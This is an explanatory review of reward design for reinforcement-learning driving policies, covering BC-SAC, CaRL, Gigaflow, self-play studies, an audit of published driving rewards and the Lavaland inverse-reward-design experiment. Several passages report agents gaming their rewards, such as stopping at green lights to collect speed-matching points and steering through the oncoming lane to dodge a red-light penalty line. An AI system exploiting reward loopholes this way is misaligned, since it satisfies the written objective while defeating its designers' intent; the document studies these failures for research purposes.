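| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

Route progress is the distance the policy covers along the route, as a share of the human driver's distance, over all scenarios.

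On the hardest 1% of scenarios, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than adversarial imitation and 55% less often than cloning. In a test set of 1,200 segments, that is about 31 failures, compared with 51 for adversarial imitation and 69 for cloning. Its lead over adversarial imitation shrank from 1.62 percentage points on the hardest 1% to 0.44 on the hardest half. Over all scenarios, adversarial imitation was ahead by 0.36 points, about as much as its results varied between seeds. The reward therefore added little or nothing to a good imitation method in everyday traffic.

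Training on reward alone did better than behavior cloning on the hardest 1% of situations but worse on the rest. This is consistent with the reward mattering most where demonstrations are least useful.

However, difficult scenarios can still have human demonstrations. These policies had trained on 400,000 hard segments, each showing how a human got through. Training on only the hardest 1%, or 40,000 segments, was a closer test of scarcity. On the test set of the hardest 10%, cloning's failure rate rose from 3.45% to 7.84%, while BC-SAC's rose only from 2.01% to 2.96%. But BC-SAC also had fewer scenes in which to practise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer demonstrations. BC-SAC's route progress fell to 75% and varied widely between seeds.

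### Slower driving

BC-SAC's main drawback was that it made less progress, covering 88% of the human's distance, about ten percentage points less than either imitation method. This is unsurprising, since the reward does not penalise stopping and every metre driven risks a penalty.

A slower car also covers less road in ten seconds, so it has less chance to crash, and this may explain some of the safety gain. The study reports progress only over all scenarios. If those progress figures also hold for the hardest 1%, dividing each failure rate by progress gives 2.96% for BC-SAC and 4.36% for adversarial imitation, so BC-SAC's rate would still be about a third lower. Slow driving can also be dangerous. In one scenario, the policy trained on reward alone slowed down in an intersection and another car hit it from behind.

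Lu and colleagues found that a small extra reward for progress made the car cover much more of the route without a major loss of safety, but a large one made performance worse.

The researchers tested this and several other variations on a tenth of the hard training data. Penalties graded by distance led to fewer crashes and road departures than a binary reward of −1 for either event and 0 otherwise. A binary reward is the same whether the car passes another at 5 centimetres or 2 metres, so the policy isn't penalised for getting too close until it makes contact. Results were best when the two penalties were balanced, each included a small safety margin, and imitation was balanced against reward. They had to find this last balance by trial and error, which they list as a limitation.

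### How the cars still failed

The researchers sorted a sample of 80 failures by type, 40 for each of two methods.

| Type of failure | BC-SAC | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping something with the side of the car | 8 | 16 |
| Driving into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
| Leaving the road | 2 | 8 |
| Running a red light and colliding | 1 | 2 |
| Entering another lane and colliding | 7 | 0 |
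| Being hit after departing from the recorded drive | 15 | 6 |

Clipping and leaving the road, which the reward penalises directly, made up a smaller share of BC-SAC's failures, while lane errors made up a larger share. The reward has no term for lanes, traffic lights or any other traffic rule, so the policy had to learn these from the human drivers. Once it leaves the states they recorded, the objective gives it no signal about which lane to use. The seven lane collisions fit that explanation, although the sample is small.

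The 15 cases in the last row come from the replayed traffic. If the policy brakes where the human didn't, the recorded car behind keeps going and runs into it, whereas a real driver would probably have slowed down. The reward is correct, because the cars do collide in the simulator, but the simulator wrongly predicts what the other car would do. The formula for the return gap leaves out this error because it assumes the same environment in training and in use. In an unfamiliar state, an accurate reward can therefore still teach the wrong behaviour, such as never braking when someone is close behind.

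Lu and colleagues limited the problem by using short segments and relying on imitation to keep the car near its recorded path. They recommended reactive traffic as a next step.

### Scenes without a human driver

Zhang, Tu and colleagues at the self-driving company Waabi trained simulated traffic for highway scenes. In *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (2023), they criticised BC-SAC's imitation term because it gives a training signal only in states that the expert visited. When they combined cloning with a reward, their simulated agents committed fewer infractions than with cloning alone but still drove unnaturally.

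The team instead lets the policy drive from the start of a recording and penalises its distance from the human's path at each later moment, so imitation can correct the policy even after it has drifted.

Waabi also tested the reward in scenes with no human driver to imitate. Safety engineers designed 25 kinds of hazard, such as a sudden cut-in, and a program varied the positions and speeds to make 333 scenes. The only training signal in these scenes was a penalty of −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. On held-out scenes of the same kinds, the collision rate fell from 12.1% with imitation alone to 3.6%. On 11 new kinds of hazard, it fell from 11.8% to 5.0%. This is stronger evidence than Waymo's that a reward can replace missing demonstrations, though the test sets were small, with 166 and 84 scenes.

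Along with the gain, ordinary driving became slightly less human-like. After five seconds, the simulated cars were on average 5.2 metres from where the human had been, compared with 4.5 metres for imitation alone. Training on difficult scenes from the team's own recordings, which is closer to Waymo's approach, did not transfer well to the generated hazards, but the team had only 465 recorded training scenes to choose from.

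### Cameras and language models

In later work at Waymo, Peng, Luo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to fine-tune simulated road users that had first learned by imitation, and reported fewer collisions (*Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine Tuning for Autonomous Driving*, 2024).

BC-SAC received the positions of other vehicles directly, whereas the policy trained in *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drives from camera images. *RAD* used 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a street from recordings so that a computer can render it from new viewpoints. The policy first learned to imitate human drivers from 2,000 hours of recordings, then trained in reconstructions of risky, dense traffic with different mixtures of reward and imitation.

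In 337 new scenes, the collision rate was 22.9% after further training on imitation alone, 14.3% on reward alone, and 8.9% with four reward updates per imitation update. With eight reward updates per imitation update, it rose to 12.5%. The policy trained on reward alone strayed about 45% further from the human's path than the one trained on imitation alone, while the four-to-one mixture strayed only 8% further. Combining the two again worked better than using either alone, and by a larger margin than in Waymo's study.

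The form of the reward mattered here too. A penalty given only for a collision or a large departure from the human's path did not help, and the collision rate was 24.9%. Results improved when Gao and colleagues added training terms that indicated which way to correct, such as braking for a collision ahead or steering right for an obstacle on the left.

Their simulator ended a run when the car strayed too far from the human's path, because the rendered images became unreliable there. This kept the policy out of very unfamiliar states, so it could not learn to recover from them. The other traffic was again a replay.

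Some newer rewards also rely more on recordings than Waymo's did. *Apollo World* (2026), from the Chinese company Baidu, describes simulated traffic that learns by cloning, then by imitation on its own simulated drives, and finally from a reward with six penalties. Three of these compare the agent with the recorded driver, including one for driving too slowly. The slowness penalty discourages the excessive caution seen in BC-SAC, but a scene without a human driver has no recorded speed to compare with. The heaviest penalties, for collisions and for crossing hard boundaries, do not require a recorded driver.

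*MAGNIFIED* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that a safety reward need not slow the car down. The team, which included several of BC-SAC's developers, fine-tuned a vision-language model that writes an eight-second driving plan as a list of coordinates. They penalised each point that overlapped another road user or lay off the road. With the best overall weighting, the share of plans with an overlap fell from 10.1% to 8.6%, the share that left the road fell from 5.6% to 3.7%, and route progress rose from 95% to 103% of the human driver's.

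When the researchers penalised only overlaps, scoring each point in the plan reduced the overlap rate to 8.8%, while adding the same penalties into one score for the whole plan reduced it only to 9.9%. Plans also left the road slightly more often than before training, presumably because the reward didn't penalise doing so. These tests scored plans against recorded traffic, and the car never carried out a plan and then planned again, so they show little about how well it recovers from its own mistakes.

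In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) let the car keep driving in the CARLA simulator. They started from a vision-language model trained by imitation, then used reinforcement learning to train small corrections to its planned path and speed. Their reward combined progress along the route with penalties for unsafe driving, and a serious violation ended the run. *AXE* (2026), a report on a driving competition entry, describes a similar reward that multiplies route completion by a measure of how well the car stays aligned with its lane.

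On 36 difficult routes of one to two kilometres, the imitation-trained model of Shi and colleagues succeeded on none. After training with the reward, it succeeded on 25%. On routes averaging 150 metres, an earlier version of the model improved only from 67.3% to 68.2%. Mistakes have more time to compound on longer routes, so a reward for the states the policy itself reaches should help most there. On the short routes, success at giving way rose from 53% to 69%, but success in traffic-sign scenarios fell from 83% to 68%, even though the reward penalised running red lights and stop signs.

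This training took about six days on 40 graphics processors and used 100 million simulated steps. *OPTED* (2026) attributes the heavy computation in such training to the number of steps reinforcement learning needs and the work of rendering camera images for each one. It proposes returning to DAgger's approach, in which a teacher labels the states the policy reaches, and using a teacher that does not need rendered images. If such a teacher is available, a reward is no longer the only practical way to train in states that human drivers never recorded.

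The amount of human data needed may also be small. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained policies mainly by self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive all the vehicles. They used 30 minutes of human driving to keep the policies' behaviour human-like. In tests with replayed human traffic, these policies caused collisions in 0.7% of scenarios, compared with 2.1% for self-play without the human data and 1.6% for an imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving. The ranking was the same on the 200 hardest scenarios, but the collision rate of the policies trained with 30 minutes of human driving rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

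## Detailed and simple driving rewards compared

Waymo's BC-SAC could use a reward with only two penalties because the car learned everything else by imitating human drivers. Without imitation, the reward has to encourage the car to make progress as well as keep it safe. Designers have mostly done this by adding up many terms, such as speed, lane position and heading. Each term, and the balance between them, then has to be right even in situations the designer never considered.

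### An audit of published rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. It develops eight checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first four in this table reveals a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward contains hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless |
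| Order of preference | A trip that people agree is worse earns more |
| Risk tolerance | Driving earns more than staying parked even at a crash rate that people would reject |
| Loopholes | The trained policy has a bad habit that the reward encourages |
| Missing outcomes | The reward leaves out something that matters, such as the passengers' experience |
| Redundant terms | Two terms count the same outcome |
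| Trial and error | The designers adjusted the reward until their agent drove well |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits details such as the discount factor or what ends a run |

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 rewards contained shaping. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Eight of the 13 came from publications they studied in detail, and none of those eight publications separated the shaping from the task's own reward or discussed a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping.

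To check the order of preference, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. The reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage and 2 points for moving completely into the opposite lane. On a 1-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and then crashes in the opposite lane halfway along gets

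500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501 points

The parked car gets 0, and a car that completes the route gets 1,003. The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed this comparison gave the crash a higher return than staying parked, although one of the seven was for a racing game.

A policy that can finish the route still has no reason to crash, since it would lose about 500 points. The fault matters when the real choice is between driving with some risk and not driving at all. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked earned as much as driving. One of the two rewards that passed the earlier comparison was for crossing an intersection. They estimated its return at 0.8 for a successful crossing, −1 for staying put and −10.1 for a crash. If p is the share of crossings that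 succeed, driving and staying put earn the same when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

This gives p ≈ 0.835, or about five successes per crash. As each crossing is about 20 metres long, driving earns more reward than not driving even if the car crashes every 110 metres. Under the strictest of the nine rewards, the same is true at about one crash per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the crash rate Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

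Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic crash penalty could teach an untrained policy never to move, and suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. All eight teams that told them how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned this way may suit only the conditions of the tuning runs, and that nobody knows its effects in other situations.

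### Frequent rewards and prescriptive rewards

In Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, the researchers replaced most of these terms with one for progress along the route. They compared their reward with that of Roach, a widely used driving agent for CARLA. Roach's reward adds up terms for how close the car is to a desired speed, position and heading, all of which come from handwritten rules. Knox and colleagues give the formula for an earlier reward of this kind:

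r = (1 − |v* − v|/40) − 0.5 × d/2 − 0.5 × h

Here v is the car's speed in km/h, v* is the target speed set by the rules, d is the distance in metres from a planned path, and h is a measure of heading error between 0 and 1. The rules lower v* near obstacles and set it to zero at a red light. A car that follows the rules exactly gets 1 point at every step.

CaRL's reward for a step is

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

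RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step. Each soft penalty factor p is 1 if the car obeys a particular rule and less than 1 if it doesn't. T is 1 if the car collides or runs a red light and 0 otherwise. Either infraction ends the run, as does leaving the road, running a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route or standing still for over 90 seconds.

Suppose a car completes 0.05% of its route in one step while driving 4 km/h over the speed limit, halfway between the centre of its lane and the lane marking. Each of these violations has a factor of 0.5, so the car gets 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125 points. Driving on the wrong side of the road has a factor of 0. Because the factors multiply the reward for progress, bad driving can reduce that reward to zero but not below it. Even before the car has learned to drive smoothly, it therefore gets no more reward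 for standing still than for driving, unless a collision or a red light brings the penalty T.

Both rewards are dense because they give feedback at nearly every step, but they differ in how prescriptive they are. Roach's reward specifies a speed and a path, while CaRL's mostly leaves the agent to find them. This matters in unfamiliar states, where a prescriptive reward is correct only if its rules describe good driving. A reward for route completion needs a correct measurement of the car's progress and infractions, which a simulator can provide in any state.

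Lane changes in Roach illustrate the problem. A route planner sets in advance where the car should change lanes, with no information about where other vehicles will be, and a training run ends if the car strays 3.5 metres from the planned lane. If another vehicle is in the way, the agent has to stop in the middle of the road and wait, but it often failed to stop and collided.

CaRL's reward also prescribes some driving behaviour. Without the penalty for leaving the centre of the lane, the agent learned to drive but treated the whole road surface as one wide lane. Jaeger and colleagues also limit acceleration and turning for comfort, but only loosely, and acknowledge that the resulting ride might be uncomfortable in a real car.

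### Waiting at green lights

Some agents trained with Roach's reward learned to stop at green lights. CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly, and a car stopped at a red light gets the full reward for matching the desired speed, which is zero.

Suppose a light is red for 50 seconds and green for 10, with ten steps per second, and the target speed is 30 km/h on green. Under the formula above, a car that never moves gets 1 point per step on red and 1 − 30/40 = 0.25 on green. It earns 525 points per cycle, compared with 600 for perfect driving. A skilled driver would score higher by going, but a beginner who moves off risks a crash that ends the run. Waiting is therefore a local optimum, meaning small changes to the policy lower its return even though a very different policy would do better.

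Jaeger and colleagues observed this behaviour after about 2 million training steps. Many agents later learned to drive through, but they still slowed down when approaching a green light, presumably to improve their chances of catching the next red one. In one example the car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second, then sped up to 5 after passing the light.

CaRL's reward closes this loophole because a full route is worth 100 points and each part counts only once. A car stopped at a light earns no points, whatever the colour, so the agent can't gain by prolonging the run. It also can't collect unlimited points by going round in circles, as the simulated bicycle did.

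### Larger batches and more practice

PPO, the learning algorithm, updates the policy using groups of recorded steps called mini-batches. The simpler reward gives the agent less guidance, and with the standard mini-batch of 256 steps it led to worse driving than Roach's reward. Jaeger and colleagues trained five agents for each combination of the two rewards and two mini-batch sizes, then tested them on 36 CARLA routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 dangerous situations. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction.

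| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 steps | Mini-batch of 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With Roach's reward and large mini-batches, the agents got stuck standing still on many routes, which earned good scores for position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps removes random variation that would help the policy escape a local optimum. By the end of training, the agents had begun to accelerate but couldn't yet steer, so they might have improved with more practice.

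Large mini-batches let many simulators collect data in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues used mini-batches of 16,384 to increase training from 10 million to 300 million steps, and the driving score rose from 31 to 64. The starting score was 31 instead of 38 because they had also widened the agent's view of the road, which made the task harder to learn at first. They did not train an agent on Roach's reward for 300 million steps, so the rise to 64 measures the effect of longer training and larger batches, which the simpler reward made usable.

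Imitation came close to the same result. A policy that copied a rule-based driving program scored 62. The program itself scored 73, but it used information about upcoming hazards that a real car wouldn't have. CaRL's most common failures were missing motorway exits and hitting cars that ran red lights. CaRL had trained in the test towns and on the same seven types of hazard, so the result shows that a reward can replace demonstrations in these situations, but it doesn't test driving in new towns.

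### Crashes and parked cars under CaRL's reward

CaRL's reward would wrongly score a car that crashes halfway along its route above a parked car. The crashed car keeps 50 points for progress and loses 1, leaving 49, while the parked car gets 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that an agent early in training wouldn't lose points by starting to drive. An agent that could have finished the route scores 51 points less if it crashes halfway, because it also misses the points for the rest of the route. With a tenth of the route left, the same crash lowers its score by only 11 points, although it does just as much damage.

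Jaeger and colleagues had to change the reward for nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded human driving. Its scenes last 15 seconds, and a car that had completed its route had no more points to lose by crashing. Agents drove aggressively to make quick progress. The researchers cut the route reward to 40% of its usual weight and added 60 points for surviving the whole scene, spread evenly over its steps.

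A parked car now gets 60 points. A car that crashes halfway through both the route and the scene gets 20 + 30 − 0.4 = 49.6, so this version passes the comparison. However, a car can still take a lot of risk without scoring below a parked one. If it completes 21% of its trips and crashes halfway through the rest, it averages about 60 points.

A third version for nuPlan added separate rewards for comfort, obeying the speed limit and keeping a safe time gap. These rewards and twice as much training raised the score in reactive traffic from 90.6 to 93.1 out of 100. But in early tests in CARLA, the same kind of reward made driving worse, because a parked car earns the maximum on all three added terms. In nuPlan, the agent soon learns not to park, because the car starts the scene moving at the human driver's speed and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops.

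Jaeger and colleagues point out that replayed traffic also helped BC-SAC. The recorded cars would hit the learning car if it parked, which gave it some of the incentive to drive that BC-SAC's two penalties did not provide. In a simulator where traffic avoids stopped cars, the same reward could teach the car to park.

### Self-play with no human drivers

Early in self-play, every copy of the policy drives badly, so the policy trains on many situations that human recordings rarely contain, and the reward has to score all of these situations.

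Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in 2025, trained this way without any human driving data. It kept a detailed reward, with nine individually tuned terms by Cornelisse and colleagues' count, but varied the weights at random between drivers and gave each driver its own weights as an input. Some drivers put avoiding a collision above almost everything else, while others made little effort to avoid one, so the policy also learned to deal with reckless drivers.

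*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) cites Gigaflow's result of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road. A detailed reward can therefore produce very good driving, at least in simulation, but it may need more practice than a simple one. Gigaflow used about a trillion samples, compared with a billion for the version of CaRL tuned for nuPlan, and the two had similar nuPlan scores of 93.8 and 93.1. The sample counts aren't directly comparable, because Gigaflow counts a sample for every vehicle at every step, and Jaeger and colleagues estimate that the two needed similar amounts of computing overall.

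Sisask and colleagues tried to build on Gigaflow using a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy a car. Their reward has terms for reaching waypoints, staying near the centre of the lane, facing along the road and keeping moving. It penalises collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and crossing the stop line at a red light. They trained two networks for eight to ten days each, and the one that was better at avoiding collisions gained the equivalent of 57 years of driving experience.

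On three CARLA benchmarks, that network had driving scores of 29, 17 and 23, compared with 93, 99 and 92 for Gigaflow. It was about a tenth of Gigaflow's size and, unlike Gigaflow, had never trained on CARLA's maps. It still avoided other vehicles and pedestrians about as well as Gigaflow did, colliding with them 16 times across all three benchmarks. So what it learned from the collision penalty carried over to unfamiliar roads.

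Compliance with traffic rules carried over less well. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and estimated that about 84% occurred because CARLA and their own simulator define the offence differently. CARLA counts a violation when a car has crossed the stop line before the light turns red but hasn't fully entered the intersection, while their simulator doesn't.

The remaining 16% were reward hacking. In the training simulator, a red light was a coloured line across the lane entering the intersection, and a car lost points only if it touched that line. Some cars drove round it through the oncoming lane. The penalty was correct for cars in their own lane, presumably the case the designers had in mind, but did not apply to cars in the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues propose adding a penalty for driving through the intersection on red. They could not explain why Gigaflow,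 whose reward seemed very similar, had so few of these violations.

The reward had no term for stop signs because the Tartu map didn't distinguish them from yield signs. In 62% of the 117 recorded violations, the car had no need to give way. In 24% it stopped to give way but in the wrong place, and in 14% it created a dangerous situation. In a separate test, two cars approached an intersection on a collision course, one on the main road and one behind a stop line. They never collided in 63 trials, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines from the policy, only one outcome changed.

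The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority. This works among copies of the same policy because they share the same habits, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait. The reward correctly accounts for the danger of a collision but not for the convention people use to avoid one.

A more detailed reward can supply some of these conventions. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu et al., 2026) used self-play to train cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, with separate rewards and physics for each. For example, pedestrians lose points for walking in the road, and a car's collision penalty doubles if it hits a pedestrian. On a Waymo benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, SHRED scored 0.631 and Gigaflow 0.619. A version of SHRED with the same rewards and physics for everyone scored 0.604, but it also shared more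 of the network between road users, so the drop can't be attributed to the rewards alone.

### Adding human habits to self-play

Human data can also supply conventions that are hard to write down. Cornelisse and colleagues used a sparse reward, with 1 point for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They cloned a policy from a small amount of human driving, then penalised the self-play policy for differing from this clone, which they call an anchor. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they differ.

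Unlike the imitation term in BC-SAC, this penalty applies in the states that the self-play policy visits. It therefore gives feedback at every step, even though the task's reward is sparse. In states where no human has driven, the penalty relies on the anchor's prediction of what a human would do.

The anchor reduced collisions and made driving calmer. Trips took 64 steps on average instead of 38, and the share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. But cars left the road in 1.4% of scenarios with 30 minutes of human data, compared with 0.6% without any. The rate was still 1.1% with 30 hours of data, so a shortage of demonstrations probably doesn't fully explain the increase.

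*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much stronger guide, a reference model trained on Waymo's large collection of human driving. At each step, this model receives the whole scene and estimates the probability that a human would take each possible action. The paper tested two ways of using these estimates: a reward equal to the log probability of the action the car took, and a KL penalty.

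These look similar but teach different things. For a policy π and a reference model ρ, the penalty in one state satisfies

−KL = Σₐ π(a) log ρ(a) + H(π)

The sum is the expected likelihood reward, and H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its actions are. Suppose that 60% of human drivers turn left at a junction and 40% turn right. A policy that always turns left has a higher expected likelihood reward (log 0.6 ≈ −0.51) than one that matches the human proportions (about −0.67). But its KL penalty is also higher, at 0.51 compared with 0.

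The results fit this difference. Realism is a score on Waymo's benchmark, and the last column gives the average distance from the recorded human path in the closest of several simulated runs.

| Training signal | Realism | Distance from human path |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.70 | 14.4 m |
| Goal reward and likelihood reward | 0.69 | 21.1 m |
| Goal reward and KL penalty | 0.73 | 4.1 m |
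| Safety penalties and KL penalty | 0.74 | 4.7 m |
| Safety penalties, KL penalty and likelihood reward | 0.74 | 4.7 m |

The likelihood reward scored every action but did not make driving more human-like. A further reason may be that the likelihood counts towards the return, so a car can raise its return by seeking out states in which the reference model is confident about the next action. The KL penalty gave the car no such incentive because it was a separate part of the training objective that compared the two policies in each state.

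Chang and colleagues argue that the reference model can guide the policy in self-play states that no recording contains. They found that the model's quality mattered surprisingly little. A policy trained with a small reference model that scored only 0.64 for realism still reached 0.73, so the policy did not simply inherit the model's mistakes. But the benchmark compares simulated traffic with recorded human trips, so it can't establish whether the model's guidance is right in a state that no human driver has been in. It even gave a low map score to a car that safely drove straight on where the human had turned into a car park.

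## Designed rewards in untested terrain: the Lavaland experiment

The red-light penalty in the Tartu simulator did not cover cars in the oncoming lane. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed a way for an agent to allow for such gaps. The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and as informative only about the environments the designer was thinking of.

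In the example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, and it behaves well. Later the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour in her tests, so they give no reason to prefer the reward she wrote to one that penalises lava.

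### From one written reward to many possible ones

The method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of dirt, grass and lava squares on a route. If f is the list of these counts and w is the list of their weights, the route's true return is w·f.

The first step is a model of the designer. She knows what she wants but can't write it down perfectly, so she tends to choose a proxy that makes the robot behave well on the training map. Let f be the average counts for the routes the robot takes there when it follows a given proxy. Then

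P(proxy | w) = exp(β w·f) / Z(w)

The constant β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. When β is zero, she picks a proxy at random, and when it is high, she almost always picks one that leads to the best route. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·f) over all the proxies she could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The second step applies Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis into a probability for each hypothesis:

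P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·f) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, or how plausible each set of weights was before anyone saw the proxy. The result is a distribution over true rewards. It depends on the proxy only through f, the behaviour that the proxy leads to in training.

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over six squares of dirt and one over four squares of grass. Each dirt square deducts 1 point. The robot doesn't know whether the true deduction is 1 or 3 points for a grass square, or 0 or 10 for a lava square, and at first considers all four combinations equally likely. Alice's reward deducts 1 point per dirt square and 3 per grass square and leaves out lava, so the robot takes the dirt route. Let β be 1, and assume that equal numbers of the possible proxies lead to each route.

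If the true penalty for grass is 3, the dirt route loses 6 points and the grass route loses 12. The chance that Alice writes a reward leading over dirt is then e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹²), or 99.8%. If the penalty is only 1, the grass route loses 4 points, and the chance falls to e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), or 12%. Bayes' rule therefore gives a probability of 89% that the penalty is 3.

Neither route crosses lava, so the lava count is zero and lava's weight drops out of every term. The probability that lava carries a penalty of 10 therefore stays at 50% after Alice writes her reward. A more skilful designer or a hundred more tests on the same map wouldn't change that.

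### Choosing a route by its worst case

The robot still needs a rule for acting on this distribution. On a new map, it can take a shortcut over three squares of dirt and one of lava, or a detour over nine squares of dirt.

| | Short cut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's reward, taken literally | −3 | −9 |
| True return if lava costs 0 | −3 | −9 |
| True return if lava costs 10 | −13 | −9 |
| Average of the two | −8 | −9 |
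| Worst case | −13 | −9 |

A robot that follows Alice's reward literally takes the short cut. A robot that maximises the average over possible rewards does too, because this is equivalent to planning with a single reward in which lava has a penalty of 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sampled possible rewards from the distribution and planned for the worst of them, which makes the robot take the detour.

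*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example for a reward learned from demonstrations. An agent knows the reward of every tile except one, which lies on the shortest path to the goal. When it plans with the average reward, it values the shortcut at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2. When it subtracts two standard deviations from the average, the shortcut's value falls to 2.7 and the agent takes the detour.

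The planner can compute the worst case once for the whole route or separately at every step. Suppose the new map also contains ice, and the sample contains two possible reward functions. One gives −10 for a lava square and 0 for an ice square, and the other gives 0 for lava and −10 for ice. A route that crosses one square of each scores −10 under either function, so its worst case as a whole is −10. Taking the minimum at each step gives −10 for the lava and −10 for the ice, a total of −20, even though neither function penalises both.

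Taking the minimum reward at each step is more pessimistic than taking a single minimum for the whole route, but it kept the robot out of lava much more reliably in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because the planner has only a limited sample of reward functions. The per-step minimum can rely on different sampled functions to penalise lava and ice, whereas the single minimum needs one function that penalises every dangerous terrain.

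Worst-case planning also needs a common reference point. Suppose one possible reward gives route A 5 points and route B 3, while another gives A 1 and B 2. The worst cases are 1 for A and 2 for B, so the robot takes B. Adding 10 points to both routes under the second reward still leaves B one point ahead under that reward. Because Alice's choice of proxy depends only on differences between routes, the changed reward fits the evidence as well as the original did. But the worst cases are now 5 for A and 3 for B, so the robot takes A.

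To avoid this, the planner subtracts from each score the score that the same reward gives a reference behaviour. The reference always scores zero, so it becomes the robot's default, and the robot takes another route only if that route scores higher under every reward in the sample. If the reference is the starting square, the robot tends to stay put when it is very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results by using the average features of the training routes as the reference, probably because the new maps usually still offered a route much like the old ones. They expect the best reference to vary from task to task.

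### Lavaland

The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid on which the robot moves in four directions. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Because the training maps had no lava, the coverage ratio is infinite for any policy that enters lava.

In the two simpler versions, the robot had sensors that identified the terrain. One version included a lava sensor that the written reward had never needed. The other had two sets of sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one set registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. A robot whose reward used only the first set would head for the lava. Inverse reward design treated a reward based on the other set as equally likely to be the true one, so the robot went to a target that both sets identified.

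The two harder versions had no lava sensor. The robot instead received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution whose centre and spread depended on the terrain. The intended scores were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one of these versions, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 sample squares of those three kinds. Its score for lava, which was not in the sample, was an arbitrary extrapolation. The average scores of the three terrains constrain only three combinations of the 50 weights, so many other sets of weights fit equally well but give lava very different scores. Because some of those scores are low, the worst-case planner avoids lava.

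Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava and published the results as a bar chart. With the terrain sensors, the robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided lava, while the literal robot did not. The pattern was nearly the same with the fitted linear reward, although the designer had left lava out of both the reward and the sensors.

In the last version, a classifier labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label. All the methods did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava, so on most maps it was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target, the most valuable terrain. Inverse reward design also had a harder problem, because its reward was linear in the 50 raw numbers, while the training behaviour came from labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers. It had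 to find weights that reproduced the behaviour and also estimate their uncertainty.

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) later applied the idea to a more realistic setting, a 3-D simulation in which a robot learned from demonstrations instead of a written reward. The robot avoided dangerous terrain completely in two of three test scenarios and took less risk than related methods in all three.

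### Gold, colours and computing costs

A worst-case planner avoids anything unfamiliar, whether it is good or bad. The robot would go round even a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one before, because some of the possible rewards would penalise it.

The true reward also has to be in the family of rewards that the method considers, or close to one of them, because caution doesn't help if all of those rewards share the same flaw. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. Brown dirt contains a lot of red, so a linear reward could hardly penalise red lava without also penalising dirt.

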